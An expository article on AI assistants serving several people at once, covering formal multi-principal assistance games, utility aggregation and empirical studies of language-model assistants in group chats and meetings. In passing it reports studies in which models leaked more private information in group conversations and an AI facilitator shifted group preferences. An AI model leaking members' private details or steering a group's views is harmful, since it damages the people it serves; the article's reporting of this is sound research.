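# Assistants that serve a group: formal multi-principal models and language-model practice

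## The formal models and what they assume

A group assistant is a program built on a language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) whose outputs go to or affect several people at once. It may answer messages in a team's group chat, keep the minutes of a meeting or look for a free hour in four calendars. The people whose interests it should serve are its principals, the economists' term for people who delegate a task. An assistant with one principal can try to find out what that person wants and do it, but one with several usually can't satisfy everyone because they want different things.

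The older work on assistants that serve a group is mathematical. Researchers define an idealised assistant with several principals and prove which ways of acting are efficient and when people gain by misreporting what they want. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) included office software controlled by a whole team among the uses they intended. The newer work is empirical. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 language models with several simulated users. They argue that ordinary training, where every instruction comes from a single user, leaves a model with no explicit way to represent who wants what. The proofs hold for assistants and people that meet certain conditions. An office chat may well fail those conditions, so it matters which ones each proof requires.

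### One person, one assistant

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the basic model, the assistance game, under the name in its title. A person and an assistant act in a shared environment, and at each step both receive the person's reward. This reward depends on a parameter, $\theta$, that describes what the person cares about. Only the person observes $\theta$, but both start from the same probability distribution over its possible values. Each follows a policy, a rule that fixes what to do after every possible history of observations.

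Because the person and the assistant have identical payoffs, the person gains by teaching and the assistant gains by learning, and no designer has to add either as a separate goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example about office supplies. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The assistant watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$, so if $\theta = 0.48$, the person slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would do best to make two staples, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But if the person makes two staples, the assistant infers a preference for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, the assistant can infer near-indifference and make 50 of each, worth 50. One of each therefore teaches the assistant better, and the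 person should give up 0.04 on their own work to gain 3.2 on the assistant's.

The solution of an assistance game is the best pair of policies, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe as the best that the person and the assistant could do if they coordinated perfectly before the person learned $\theta$. Later work has tried to find or approximate that pair. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier experiments mostly used around ten possible reward parameters or fewer, while its own environment has about $10^{400}$. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues let the person's preference change from round to round, as long as the play doesn't influence the changes. They give efficient learning rules, one for each side, whose total reward over many rounds approaches at least $1-1/e$, about 63%, of what the best fixed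 pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. All of this work assumes one person and an assistant with exactly the same interests.

Most of this literature still assumes shared starting probabilities. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) assumes that both players know them, citing the field's custom. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recasts the assistance game as a signalling game, in which the person sends a message about their preferences and the assistant acts on it, and makes all the parameters common knowledge. This is a strong condition because it requires that everyone knows the parameters, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

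### Several people with private rewards

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues already suggested an extension to a group of people with competing objectives. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, supplied it. Their model has $N$ people, each with a private reward function $R_i$ over states of the environment and actions in it. Each person gives the assistant one demonstration, a sequence of states and actions. The assistant observes all $N$ demonstrations and then acts, producing a sequence $\tau$ of its own. Its aim is to make

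$$W(R_1(\tau), \dots, R_N(\tau))$$

as large as possible. $W$ is a social welfare function, a rule that turns the list of everyone's rewards into one number. The utilitarian choice of $W$ is the sum, and the egalitarian choice is the smallest reward on the list, so that the assistant looks after whoever does worst. Fickinger and colleagues use the sum for their results.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the same year, describes one way to build such an assistant. The assistant uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate, for each person, the reward function under which that person's demonstrations would have been good choices. It then uses $W$ to combine the estimates and computes the policy that does best on the combination.

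In the single-person game, the assistant and the person share the same interests. Here the assistant works for $W$ while person $i$ cares about $R_i$, so their interests no longer coincide and a person may gain from a misleading demonstration. Even honest demonstrations can leave out the action with the highest total value, as Fickinger and colleagues show with two people and three actions. The actions are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to the other. Each person demonstrates their favourite, the first action or the third, so neither performs the middle action, which has a total of 0.8 against 0.6 for each of the others. The assumption that the assistant can infer what people want is therefore stronger in this model than with a single principal.

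### Three colleagues and a launch date

In this section's example, Ana, Ben and Chen must decide when to launch a product, and their assistant has four options. The numbers are utilities, which measure how good each outcome is for one person, scaled so that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Chen | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
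| Monday | 10 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| Wednesday | 7 | 6 | 6 | 19 |
| Friday | 2 | 10 | 5 | 17 |
| Postpone | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Wednesday has the highest total. It also wins under the egalitarian rule, since nobody gets less than 6 from it, while Monday leaves Ben with 1 and Friday leaves Ana with 2. Postponing is a dominated option, meaning that some alternative is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Here both Wednesday and Friday beat it for all three colleagues. (Monday doesn't, because Ben would rather postpone than launch on Monday.)

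An option that no other option dominates is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. Monday, Wednesday and Friday are all Pareto-optimal. This is a weak requirement because it rules out only dominated options and doesn't determine whose wishes should prevail. That depends on the weights, the factors that multiply each person's utility before the assistant adds them up. If the other two weights stay at 1, Monday overtakes Wednesday once Ana's weight passes 7/3, and Friday wins once Ben's passes 1.5. Raising only Chen's weight doesn't change the result, because Wednesday is already Chen's favourite.

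The weights mean little unless each person's utilities are on a fixed scale. Doubling all of Ben's numbers leaves his preferences unchanged but moves the launch to Friday, 27 against 25. The earlier paper by Fickinger and colleagues deals with this by requiring each person's utilities to add up to 1. Wednesday then still leads, at about 1.00 against 0.89 for Friday and 0.79 for Monday.

Critch and Russell study the same question for an assistant that acts over many steps. Each principal has a complete description of the task as that principal sees it: the possible states of the world, how the assistant's actions change them, what the assistant will observe, and a utility for every possible course of events. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy raises one principal's expected utility without lowering another's. Two results hold if the principals share the same beliefs and the assistant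 can mix policies, which means drawing one at random at the start and following it to the end.

- A policy that maximises $w_1 E[U_1] + \dots + w_N E[U_N]$, with every weight $w_i$ greater than zero, is Pareto-optimal.
- Every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some such sum in which no weight is negative and at least one is positive.

This weighted-sum result is related to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. A policy that maximizes the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, because any policy that was at least as good for everyone and better for someone would have a higher sum. The proof of the converse, that every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum, is geometric. Each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the principals' expected utilities. Mixing two policies gives every point on the line between them, so the set of points is convex. A Pareto-optimal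 point lies on the set's outer edge, where a flat surface can touch the set without passing through its interior, and the tilt of that surface determines the weights.

The two halves differ over zero weights. Critch and Russell state their version as a single "if and only if" with weights of zero or more. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) makes clear that this condition can admit options that are not Pareto-optimal. For instance, the launch example could include a fifth option, launching on Monday without telling Chen, worth 10 to Ana, 1 to Ben and 2 to Chen. An assistant that gives Ana all the weight scores this option and the ordinary Monday launch at 10 each, so it might pick either, even though the ordinary launch dominates the other. Requiring positive weights removes this problem, but it can also exclude some Pareto-optimal points when the plotted set has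 curved edges. Che and colleagues give an exact description for such cases, in which the assistant maximises one weighted sum, then another among the ties, and so on until a last round in which everyone's weight is positive. With a finite list of options and random draws between them, the edges are flat and a single round with positive weights is enough. The Pareto-optimal options in the launch example are therefore exactly those that have the highest weighted sum for some set of positive weights.

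### Which model assumes what

Formal models of multi-principal assistance differ in whether they assume known utilities. Critch and Russell take the principals' utilities as given, while Fickinger and colleagues model an assistant that starts without knowing the rewards and has to infer them. Fickinger and colleagues assume instead that each person has a fixed reward function and that behaviour reveals enough of it.

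| Model | Utilities | Principals | Beliefs | Who knows what | What principals do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | One fixed utility; the person knows it, the assistant learns it | One | Same prior for person and assistant | Both players know the prior | Coordinate perfectly with the assistant, in the optimal solution |
| Fickinger and colleagues | One fixed private utility each; the assistant infers them | A fixed number, $N$ | One shared model of the environment | A person's best demonstration depends on the assistant's rule and on the other demonstrations | Maximise their own utility, misleading the assistant if that pays |
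| Critch and Russell | Given | A fixed set | May differ; the fixed-weight result needs shared beliefs | Common knowledge of the policy and of one another's initial beliefs | Agree on a policy, then leave the assistant to it |
| Yang and colleagues | Given by the designers of the test, with the weights | A fixed list in each test | Private information in place of priors | The assistant sees each user's authority level | Simulated users make requests, some of them trying to get round access rules |

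Two common objections apply to the models in this table. The first, that nobody gives the assistant a list of utilities, counts against Critch and Russell's model but not Fickinger and colleagues'. The second, that people often have no settled preference to discover, counts against both.

Critch and Russell call the assumption that beliefs are common knowledge critical. If Ana learns that Ben expects a much lower chance of a server failure, she may treat his view as evidence and revise her own. Common knowledge of beliefs means that they have already made such revisions, and hearing each other out won't remove the remaining disagreement. Critch and Russell relax the condition a little in a footnote, requiring only that the disagreement persists and that the assistant can't mediate it.

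The last row of the table comes from language-model practice. Yang and colleagues cite the work of Fickinger and colleagues and use a weighted sum of utilities much like Critch and Russell's, adding hard rules about authority and access. But their tests fix the weights, utilities and permitted actions in advance. They say this measures compliance with explicit rules and leaves general preference aggregation for later work. *Harness-MU* (2026), a system for governing language-model agents with several users, similarly gives each user an unchangeable profile that includes a level of authority. These systems mostly leave out the learning of preferences, which is the purpose of an assistance game.

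### When an assumption fails

Showing that an assumption is false in an office does not yet show that a conclusion is false there. Three things can happen.

A result may still hold when one of the model's assumptions is false, because its proof may not use that assumption. For example, the three colleagues might reject policy mixing and refuse to let a random draw settle their launch date. The first half of the weighted-sum result would still hold, because its one-line proof doesn't involve randomness. Wednesday maximises a sum with positive weights, so it is Pareto-optimal. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2007) state the general principle for economic models in *Economics as robustness analysis*, which is that a false assumption is no reason to criticise a result that is robust to it.

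When an assumption fails, the conclusion may no longer hold. Without random draws, the second half of the same result fails, because a Pareto-optimal option may not maximize any weighted sum of utilities. Suppose, leaving Chen aside, that Wednesday were worth only 5 to Ana and 5 to Ben. It would still be Pareto-optimal without random draws, because Monday is worse for Ben and Friday is worse for Ana. But Wednesday scores at least as well as Monday only if Ana has at most 4/9 of the total weight, and at least as well as Friday only if she has at least 5/8. No weights meet both conditions, so an assistant that maximizes a weighted sum of utilities would never choose this compromise. If random draws are allowed, a coin flip between Monday and Friday is better for both, giving Ana 6 and Ben 5.5 on average. A conclusion also fails when the principals don't share beliefs, since Critch and Russell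 prove that the weights must then shift rather than stay fixed.

When an assumption fails, an approximate version of the theorem may still hold. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves one for Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose that an assistant scores options by a rule of its own, values random draws by their expected score, and nearly respects unanimity, in the sense that whenever everyone likes $x$ at least as much as $y$, the score of $x$ is at most $\epsilon$ below the score of $y$. Then, up to a constant, the scores are within $\epsilon/2$ of some weighted sum of the utilities on every option. If that sum is the equal-weight total from the launch example, where Wednesday leads Friday by two points, the assistant still scores Wednesday higher for any $\epsilon$ below 2. This is the most useful kind of result to look for in practice, because it lets us compare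 the size of the violation with the margin between the options.

The philosopher Alan Musgrave made a similar classification in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory* (1981), a reply to Milton Friedman's claim that the more significant a theory is, the more unrealistic its assumptions are. He separated assumptions that some factor has a negligible effect, assumptions that limit where a theory applies, and assumptions that only simplify its development. A negligibility assumption corresponds to approximate survival, and a conclusion lapses outside the domain set by a domain assumption. Simplifying assumptions match less closely, because nobody can tell whether a conclusion depends on one until somebody redoes the proof without it.

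It is fair to object to checking these models against group chats, because they were meant to show incentives and limits, not to describe products. Fickinger and colleagues show that a learning rule rewards exaggeration. This means that a user could gain by exaggerating to a scheduling bot, not that he will, and a designer would want to know about the incentive either way. They also concede that their methods cover "fairly simple problems".

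The reply is partly right, but how well it protects a result depends on whether the idealisation made the assistant's task easier or harder. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove their 63% limit even for a cooperative person who sees their own preference perfectly, so less helpful people offer no way around it. The limit applies to guarantees across all such games, though, and a particular office may be an easy case. A guarantee that relies on the same helpful person may fail when people are less helpful. Guarantees against strategic behaviour are safer, because if a perfectly calculating group member has nothing to gain by lying, neither does a less calculating one. Each idealisation has to be examined separately in this way. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni observe in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* that it is usually difficult to tell which idealisations are truly harmful,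 and economists have had much longer to study their models than anyone has had to study models of group assistants.

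## How a language-model assistant takes part in a group conversation

In the formal models, the assistant gets a separate utility function or demonstration for each principal. A language model in a group chat gets text and has to work out from it who wants what. It also has to decide whether to say anything.

### What the model receives

A chat program sends the model a list of messages, each labelled with a role. The system role holds the operator's standing instructions, the user role holds what a person wrote, and the assistant role holds the model's earlier replies. Yang and colleagues compare this single-user format with two ways of including several people.

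| Format | Roles | How messages from Ana, Ben and Chen arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Single user | System, user, assistant | Only one person writes, so the user role identifies that person |
| Multi-user, serialised | System, user, assistant | As one block of text in the user role, with a name attached to each message |
| Multi-user, native | System, one role per person, assistant | In three separate roles |

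Yang and colleagues serialised the messages for every model they tested, because none of the interfaces offered separate roles for several end users. Some interfaces add a developer role, but it doesn't distinguish one user from another.

Serialisation preserves the words and names in a conversation. If Ana asks for Monday and Ben for Friday, the model can read both requests and identify who made each. But the format has no separate record of what Ana wants overall, what information she may see, or whether her request overrides Ben's. The model has to infer this from the text each time it replies, and the name in front of a message is also only text. Software around the model can keep the missing records, as *Harness-MU* does with its user profiles.

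The style of the name labels seems to matter little. Yang and colleagues tried a phrase ("says"), a colon and explicit tags, and their access-control results were stable across all three. Giving each speaker a separate native role might work better, but their experiments can't show this. Separate roles would identify the speaker, but the software would still need somewhere to store goals and permissions.

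Training adds to the problem. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good replies, which gives it one probability distribution over replies for each context. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then adjusts the model to increase

$$E[r(x, y)],$$

where $x$ is the whole context, $y$ is the reply and $r$ is a single number standing for how much people like it. A single number isn't a fault in itself, since the weighted sum of utilities is also one number. But the weighted sum has a term for each colleague, and a designer can inspect and change the weights. The learned reward $r(x, y)$ has no such terms. If the model tends to favour Ana's date over Ben's, nobody can point to the weight responsible. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model without an explicit rule for conflicts may side with whoever writes more assertively or appears more often.

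A model that loses track of who is who makes several kinds of error. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants organised around one user that came to involve other people. Some of these assistants mistook who was speaking or whom a message was for. Others repeated an answer that a participant had already given, or merged the beliefs of several people.

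### One reply for everyone

In a shared chat, everyone sees the assistant's reply. An assistant that can only post to the group can't give Ana one explanation and Ben another, and anything private it reveals goes to everyone at once. The tests by Yang and colleagues are easier in this respect, because each simulated user has a private session and gets a personal update. Chen and colleagues report that models in one study leaked more private information in group conversations than in comparable one-to-one chats.

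A reply also takes up the attention of people who didn't ask for it, especially when it is spoken. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026), which describes a speech agent for meetings, points out that people can skim or ignore a chat message, while a spoken remark uses shared airtime and displaces whoever might have spoken next.

Silence can also harm the group. In the launch example, suppose the colleagues are leaning towards Friday and the assistant could post a comparison of the dates. If it stays silent, they choose Friday with probability $p$ and otherwise choose Wednesday. If it posts, they are certain to choose Wednesday, but the interruption reduces the value for each of them by 0.5. With equal weights, the expected total value is $17p + 19(1-p) = 19 - 2p$ if the assistant stays silent and $19 - 1.5 = 17.5$ if it posts. The assistant should therefore post only if $p$ is above 0.75.

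At $p = 0.9$, posting raises total expected utility by 0.3, but Ben would much prefer the assistant to stay silent. Posting raises Ana's expected utility by 4.0 and Chen's by 0.4, and lowers Ben's by 4.1. Choosing whether to speak can therefore favour one principal over another, just as choosing a date does, and it needs weights for the same reason.

The simple models leave this choice out. In Fickinger and colleagues' model, the assistant watches the demonstrations and then acts, so it never chooses when to act. Critch and Russell's framework can represent the choice, since doing nothing can be a possible action and the utilities cover whole sequences of events. But somebody would have to supply $p$ and how harmful an interruption would be, and both are hard to know in a live conversation.

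### How systems decide when to speak

The simplest rule is to reply only when somebody addresses the assistant. This avoids most interruptions, but it fails when the group makes a mistake that nobody notices. Ordinary training instead encourages a model to reply every time. Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) observe in *When2Speak* that it rewards the best response to a prompt, on the assumption that every prompt deserves one. A model that runs after every message must output something each time, so they reserve a symbol that means "stay silent" and train models to choose between silence and speech.

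Other designs leave the model unchanged and add a test for when it should speak. The mediator in *PROMEDIATE*, by Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), looks for clashing interpretations, negative emotions, faulty reasoning and communication failures. It scores how urgently these need intervention and speaks if the score passes a preset threshold.

Oh and colleagues' agent has a narrower job. It reads a document before the meeting and speaks when the group lacks or misstates a fact that is in the document. At each turn, it checks separately for such a problem and for signs that the participants have fixed an earlier one. Under a fixed rule, it speaks only if a problem has persisted for several turns, and it must support what it says with a sentence from the document. Waiting gives people time to correct themselves, which reduces needless interruptions but makes the agent slower to respond.

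### Experiments with simulated conversations

Nama and colleagues had language models write 16,000 conversations, each between an assistant and two to six speakers, starting from Yahoo Answers questions. They turned these into 216,799 examples, each containing up to eight recent messages and a label for whether the assistant should speak next. The assistant should speak in about one example in seven.

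The two errors measured are false interruptions, where the model speaks at a turn labeled for silence, and missed interventions, where it stays silent at a turn labeled for speech. Without special training, the open model Llama 3.1 8B interrupted at 73.1% of the turns labeled for silence and missed 12.8% of those labeled for speech. Supervised fine-tuning cut false interruptions to 4.4% but raised missed interventions to 52.1%. Reinforcement learning with separate penalties then brought the rates to 22.7% and 18.6%.

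In 100 turns, about 14 call for speech and 86 for silence. Over those turns, the last step, reinforcement learning, prevents roughly 5 missed interventions and adds roughly 16 interruptions, so it is an improvement only if a missed intervention is at least 3.4 times as bad as an interruption. The labels can't be used to check this, because they come from the language model that wrote the conversations, and no participant said when a contribution would have been welcome.

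Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues tested mediators in six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School's teaching materials, with a language model playing every party. A second language model rated how much the parties agreed. The table shows the change in this rating, in percentage points, from the first ten turns to the last ten. Each figure is an average over 30 conversations.

| Behaviour of the simulated parties | No mediator | Simple mediator | Mediator with the four-part check |
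|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.74 | 20.13 | 22.59 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.49 | 14.31 | 13.25 |
| No set style | 11.36 | 10.93 | 11.39 |
| Competing | 6.83 | 7.01 | 10.65 |

The more elaborate mediator added about 3.8 points among competing parties and about as much among accommodating ones. Among parties who avoided difficult topics, both mediators did worse than no mediator. The elaborate mediator reacted faster than the simple one in every setting, so speed alone can't explain why it helped in only some of them. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. People checked the agreement rating by comparing pairs of excerpts, and their judgement matched the direction of the rating in 91% of cases. That supports the measure, but it doesn't show that human negotiators would respond as the simulated ones did.

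The speech agent did well on a more clear-cut task. Oh and colleagues generated discussions of 180 research papers and planted 24 events in each, such as a false statement or a question that the group then answered. When the group had solved the problem, the agent stayed silent 97% of the time. It spoke up for 91% of the missing facts and 77% of the false statements. The correct answers in this task can be found in the document, but the assistant can't look up whether Ana's preference for Monday should outweigh Ben's for Friday.

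### Experiments with people

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, asked people when an AI should have contributed to their own group conversations. The study recruited 89 participants for 35 typed conversations, in which groups of two to four discussed research or planned trips and events. It used 384 factual messages, written after the conversations, that could have helped the groups, such as a price or a relevant paper. For each message, group members marked the best turn for it to appear and a window of acceptable turns, or said that it should not appear.

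Wang and colleagues gave the same messages to 15 language models in 28 configurations and asked where each message belonged in the conversation. The models read the conversation as a single user message containing every turn and speaker's name. Because the content was fixed in advance, the models could get only the timing wrong.

| Who chose the turn, and what they could see | Matched someone's best turn | Fell in someone's acceptable window |
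|---|---|---|
| Models, whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Models, five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, turn by turn | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Lay people from outside the group, turn by turn | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

The models could usually place a message well in hindsight, which a live assistant doesn't have. Under live conditions, lay people did slightly better than the average model, though the best configuration, which used Gemini 3.6 Flash, reached 32.8%. The paper gives the size of the lay comparison as 192 placements in one passage and 331 in another, so the actual number is unclear.

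Most of the models' live errors were messages sent too early. The models sent 46.4% of messages before anyone's window had opened and 1.0% after every window had closed. Wang and colleagues used another language model to classify the models' stated reasons for speaking. The models gave the message's relevance as the reason in 92.8% of cases and explicitly weighed waiting for a better moment in 0.14%.

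The model speaks too early partly because it decides again at every turn and its first "yes" is final. If it had an independent 3% chance of a mistaken "yes" at each turn, it would speak too early within 20 turns in about 46% of cases. The lay people faced the same difficulty and were early 39.7% of the time. A designer therefore needs a very low error rate per turn or a way to reverse a bad decision.

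People in the same group often disagreed about timing. They all chose the same best turn for only 30% of messages, but for 77% there was at least one turn that everyone accepted. A group assistant can therefore often speak at a time everyone accepts, even when they disagree about the best time. For the other 23%, any turn it chose would go against somebody's judgement. However, people judged a finished transcript, and a real interruption would have changed the rest of the conversation.

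Oh and colleagues let their agent interrupt in live video meetings with 23 participants. Of its 164 interventions, 163 contained correct or partly correct information, and 85% came within two turns of the problem. Together, the agent and the participants resolved 74% of the planted errors, including those that people corrected themselves. When asked to choose, participants preferred an agent that raised its hand and waited for permission over one that spoke directly. A raised hand disrupts the group less than a remark, and it lets the people in the meeting decide when the agent speaks.

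The largest of these experiments with people was about facilitation, which means helping a group talk and reach a decision. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, recruited 894 people and put them in groups of three. Each group did three tasks by text: discussing a policy question, dividing real money under rules that prevented an even split, and agreeing on a charity.

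In the first study, a language model facilitated 144 groups, following instructions the researchers wrote for each task. A language model then used the transcripts, participants' ratings and outcomes to write its own list of facilitation rules. It revised the list over several rounds, with another model judging whether each new version led to better interventions than the last. Many of the 53 rules in the final list concern restraint, such as staying silent during rapid exchanges and not reopening agreements the group has made.

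In the second study, 154 new groups had a facilitator that followed this list in all three tasks. It spoke 4.0 times per conversation, compared with 5.3 in the first study, and used 29% fewer words. On a five-point scale, reported friction and anger fell from 1.60 to 1.42. Comfort in speaking rose from 4.63 to 4.69, which was barely statistically significant.

Groups may have done worse with the facilitator that spoke less. Unanimous agreement on a charity fell from 88.2% to 83.8%, and valid divisions of the money fell from 84.6% to 76.8%. Neither drop was statistically significant, and Liu, Kuo and colleagues conclude that this facilitator preserved the outcomes. But the sample is too small to rule out a real loss, especially in the negotiation.

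The comparison is also limited because participants weren't randomly assigned to the two facilitators, and those in the second study started with a less favourable view of AI facilitation. No group worked without a facilitator, so the comparison can't show whether having one is better than having none. According to Liu, Kuo and colleagues' summary of earlier live trials, facilitation rarely improved consensus, even though participants tended to prefer it.

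They also identify a weakness in how their facilitator learned to stay silent. The judge scored each turn separately, so it could reward silence at every turn without accounting for the effect of a long absence. In the launch example, one silent turn might do little harm, but ten in a row could leave the colleagues committed to Friday before anyone had compared the dates.

### Which problems have tested remedies

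Timing is one of several problems that Chen and colleagues discuss in their review of research up to September 2026. They found 118 distinct cases in which involving more people created a risk. Researchers had implemented or tested a response for 32 of these (27%) and had only proposed one for another 70. For the remaining 16, they had done neither.

| Problem | Responses that researchers have implemented or tested | Important gap |
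|---|---|---|
| Telling people apart and taking turns | Speaker recognition with a profile for each person; training on roles and on when to stay silent | Interpreting the same expression differently for different members |
| Keeping information private | Separate private and shared memory; access checks for each participant | Recognising an unspoken expectation of privacy in shared speech |
| Coordinating wishes and plans | Asking another participant's assistant for missing information | Carrying everyone's preferences through to a workable and fair plan |
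| Controlling who can authorise actions | Permissions tied to identity; extra approval for important actions | Stopping an invalid approval before it leads to an action |
| Consent and control for people affected | Cropping video and filtering out bystanders' voices | Fairness and safety problems linked to voices and surroundings |

These counts describe the research literature and don't measure how often the problems occur in use. More than half of the studies (30 of 58) were preprints. The review may also undercount remedies, because Chen and colleagues left out papers that introduced a multi-user mechanism without tracing a specific risk to having more people involved.

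The gap in coordination matters most for comparing practice with the formal models. The only tested remedy in that row recovers missing information but doesn't combine conflicting preferences. Chen and colleagues describe a travel-planning benchmark in which assistants recovered only some of the travellers' preferences, broke group constraints and served some travellers better than others. They found no tested remedy for the planning process as a whole. The theorems on weighted sums apply once the assistant has learned what everyone wants, and in these tests assistants often failed before that point.

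## When the assistant does not know what each person wants

The weighted-sum theorem starts from a complete table of utilities, like the one for the launch date. An assistant in a group chat has to fill in that table itself, which it can do only if four claims are true:

- each person has a stable utility for each outcome;
- the assistant can learn it from what people say and do;
- the assistant can compare its strength across people, so that it knows how much of a loss for Ana a gain for Ben would justify;
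- it covers the options that the group is actually considering.

Better evidence helps the assistant learn what people want and keep up with new options, but it doesn't settle how to compare one person's utilities with another's. Two different sets of utilities can lead Ben to the same choices and still lead the assistant to different launch dates.

### What a group chat reveals

The assistant can easily get some of what it needs from a chat. *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data on dynamic group decision-making* (Lim, Sato and colleagues, 2026) takes the entries for such a table from 47 real chats in Japan, in which three to five friends picked a restaurant and then went there. GPT-5 read each chat and recorded the options, how each person felt about them and why. Specialists in travel behaviour did the same by hand. The F1 score below is 1 when the two records match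 exactly and falls when GPT-5 leaves out or invents something.

| What the model had to identify | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| The people and the restaurants | 1.00 |
| Who first proposed each restaurant | 0.99 |
| The restaurant the group chose | 0.95 |
| Whether each person liked each restaurant | 0.82 |
| How strongly each person pushed their suggestions | 0.67 |
| How readily each person went along with others | 0.41 |
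| The reasons behind each person's view | 0.38 |

The model could usually tell what people liked, but it was much worse at judging how firmly they held a view. Even if it judged firmness perfectly, the assistant still wouldn't know each person's utilities, since a person who pushes hard for Friday may care more than the others or may just be more talkative.

The model's errors also tended to overstate agreement. It recorded 9.7% of neutral reactions as positive, but only 3.5% of positive ones as neutral. In the chats where it did worst at judging responses, it classed 96% of the responses that the specialists called moderate as agreeable. It also struggled to recognise compromise. When someone accepted a restaurant because the group could agree on it, the model found the right reason in 36.7% of cases, compared with 70.8% when the reason was a schedule. If Chen writes "fine by me" about Wednesday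 to avoid an argument, an assistant with this bias would record support that Chen never expressed.

These scores may even be too high. The specialists judged the friends' feelings from the chats, so if a polite "yes" misled both the specialist and the model, the model's wrong answer would count as correct.

Stability is a separate problem. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that when language models estimate what things are worth to a person in dollars, the estimates depend on the model and on how the researcher asks. People's own stated values also shift with the wording of a question. The paper therefore suggests asking whether the model is less consistent than the people it stands in for, which is a fairer test than perfect consistency. (Preferences can also change during a discussion, which raises further problems for the formal models.)

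An assistant that takes part in a group's discussion can change the preferences it is trying to measure. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) recruited 879 people to help divide $7,200 among nine charities. In each round, people privately split a budget among three charities, discussed it for five minutes in groups of three, and split it again. Facilitation by a language model didn't significantly increase agreement, but it moved the share of some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. The finding about shares came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

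In the same experiments, people said they preferred the facilitator mainly because it made the discussion more inclusive, but neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. A designer therefore can't treat a feeling of inclusion as evidence that the assistant has heard from everyone. The private split at the start of each round is more useful because it collects quiet members' views before they can defer to anyone.

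The list of options can change too. The friends in the restaurant study proposed places as they talked, 308 in all, an average of between six and seven per chat. If Ben suggests launching on Wednesday to a tenth of the customers, Ana and Chen may have said nothing that covers it. The assistant could predict their reactions from the reasons they gave for other options, but GPT-5 recovered reasons less well than anything else, so it would be safer to ask them.

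### Why choices don't fix the scale

Suppose the assistant could learn everything that Ben's choices might reveal. His utilities are 1 for Monday, 6 for Wednesday and 10 for Friday. Offered a gamble that gives him Friday with probability $p$ and Monday otherwise, he prefers it to a certain Wednesday if

$$10p + 1(1-p) > 6,$$

which means that $p$ is above 5/9. If we double his numbers, the condition becomes $20p + 2(1-p) > 12$, and $p$ must again be above 5/9. The same cancellation happens for every other gamble, so no choice Ben could make would tell the assistant which set of numbers is right. The equal-weight total, however, depends on it, which is why doubling Ben's numbers moved the launch to Friday.

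| Option | Ana | Ben, doubled | Chen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Wednesday | 7 | 12 | 6 | 25 |
| Friday | 2 | 20 | 5 | 27 |
| Postpone | 1 | 6 | 2 | 9 |

This is the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility. It would be easy to avoid if there were no good reason to add utilities in the first place, but Harsanyi's 1955 theorem provides one. He assumed that each person evaluates gambles by expected utility, that the group's ranking of options does so too, and that whenever everyone is indifferent between two options, the group's ranking treats them as equal. It follows that the group's score for an option, $S$, has the form

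$$S = w_1U_1 + \dots + w_NU_N + c.$$

The proof first notes that two options that give everyone the same utilities must get the same score, so the score depends only on the list of utilities. In a coin flip between two options, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities for the two options, and the score is halfway between the two scores. Other probabilities give the corresponding weighted averages, and only a weighted sum of the utilities plus a constant behaves this way. If the ranking also favours any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody, the weights can all be positive.

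Harsanyi's theorem justifies adding people's numbers together but doesn't determine the weights. Doubling Ben's numbers and halving his weight leads to the same choice, so "equal weights" means nothing until somebody fixes a scale for each person's numbers. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by asking which option a person would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the group, with that individual's tastes as well as their circumstances. But to answer, the person has to compare being Ana on a Monday with being Ben on a Friday, and the numbers don't provide that comparison.

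Harsanyi thought people could compare their own utility with someone else's by imagining themselves in that person's position. Lionel Robbins, an economist who had raised the problem in the 1930s, objected that no observation could show such a judgement to be right or wrong. The economist Amartya Sen later added that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem describe choices between gambles and needn't measure how well someone's life goes, so their sum may not be the group's total welfare.

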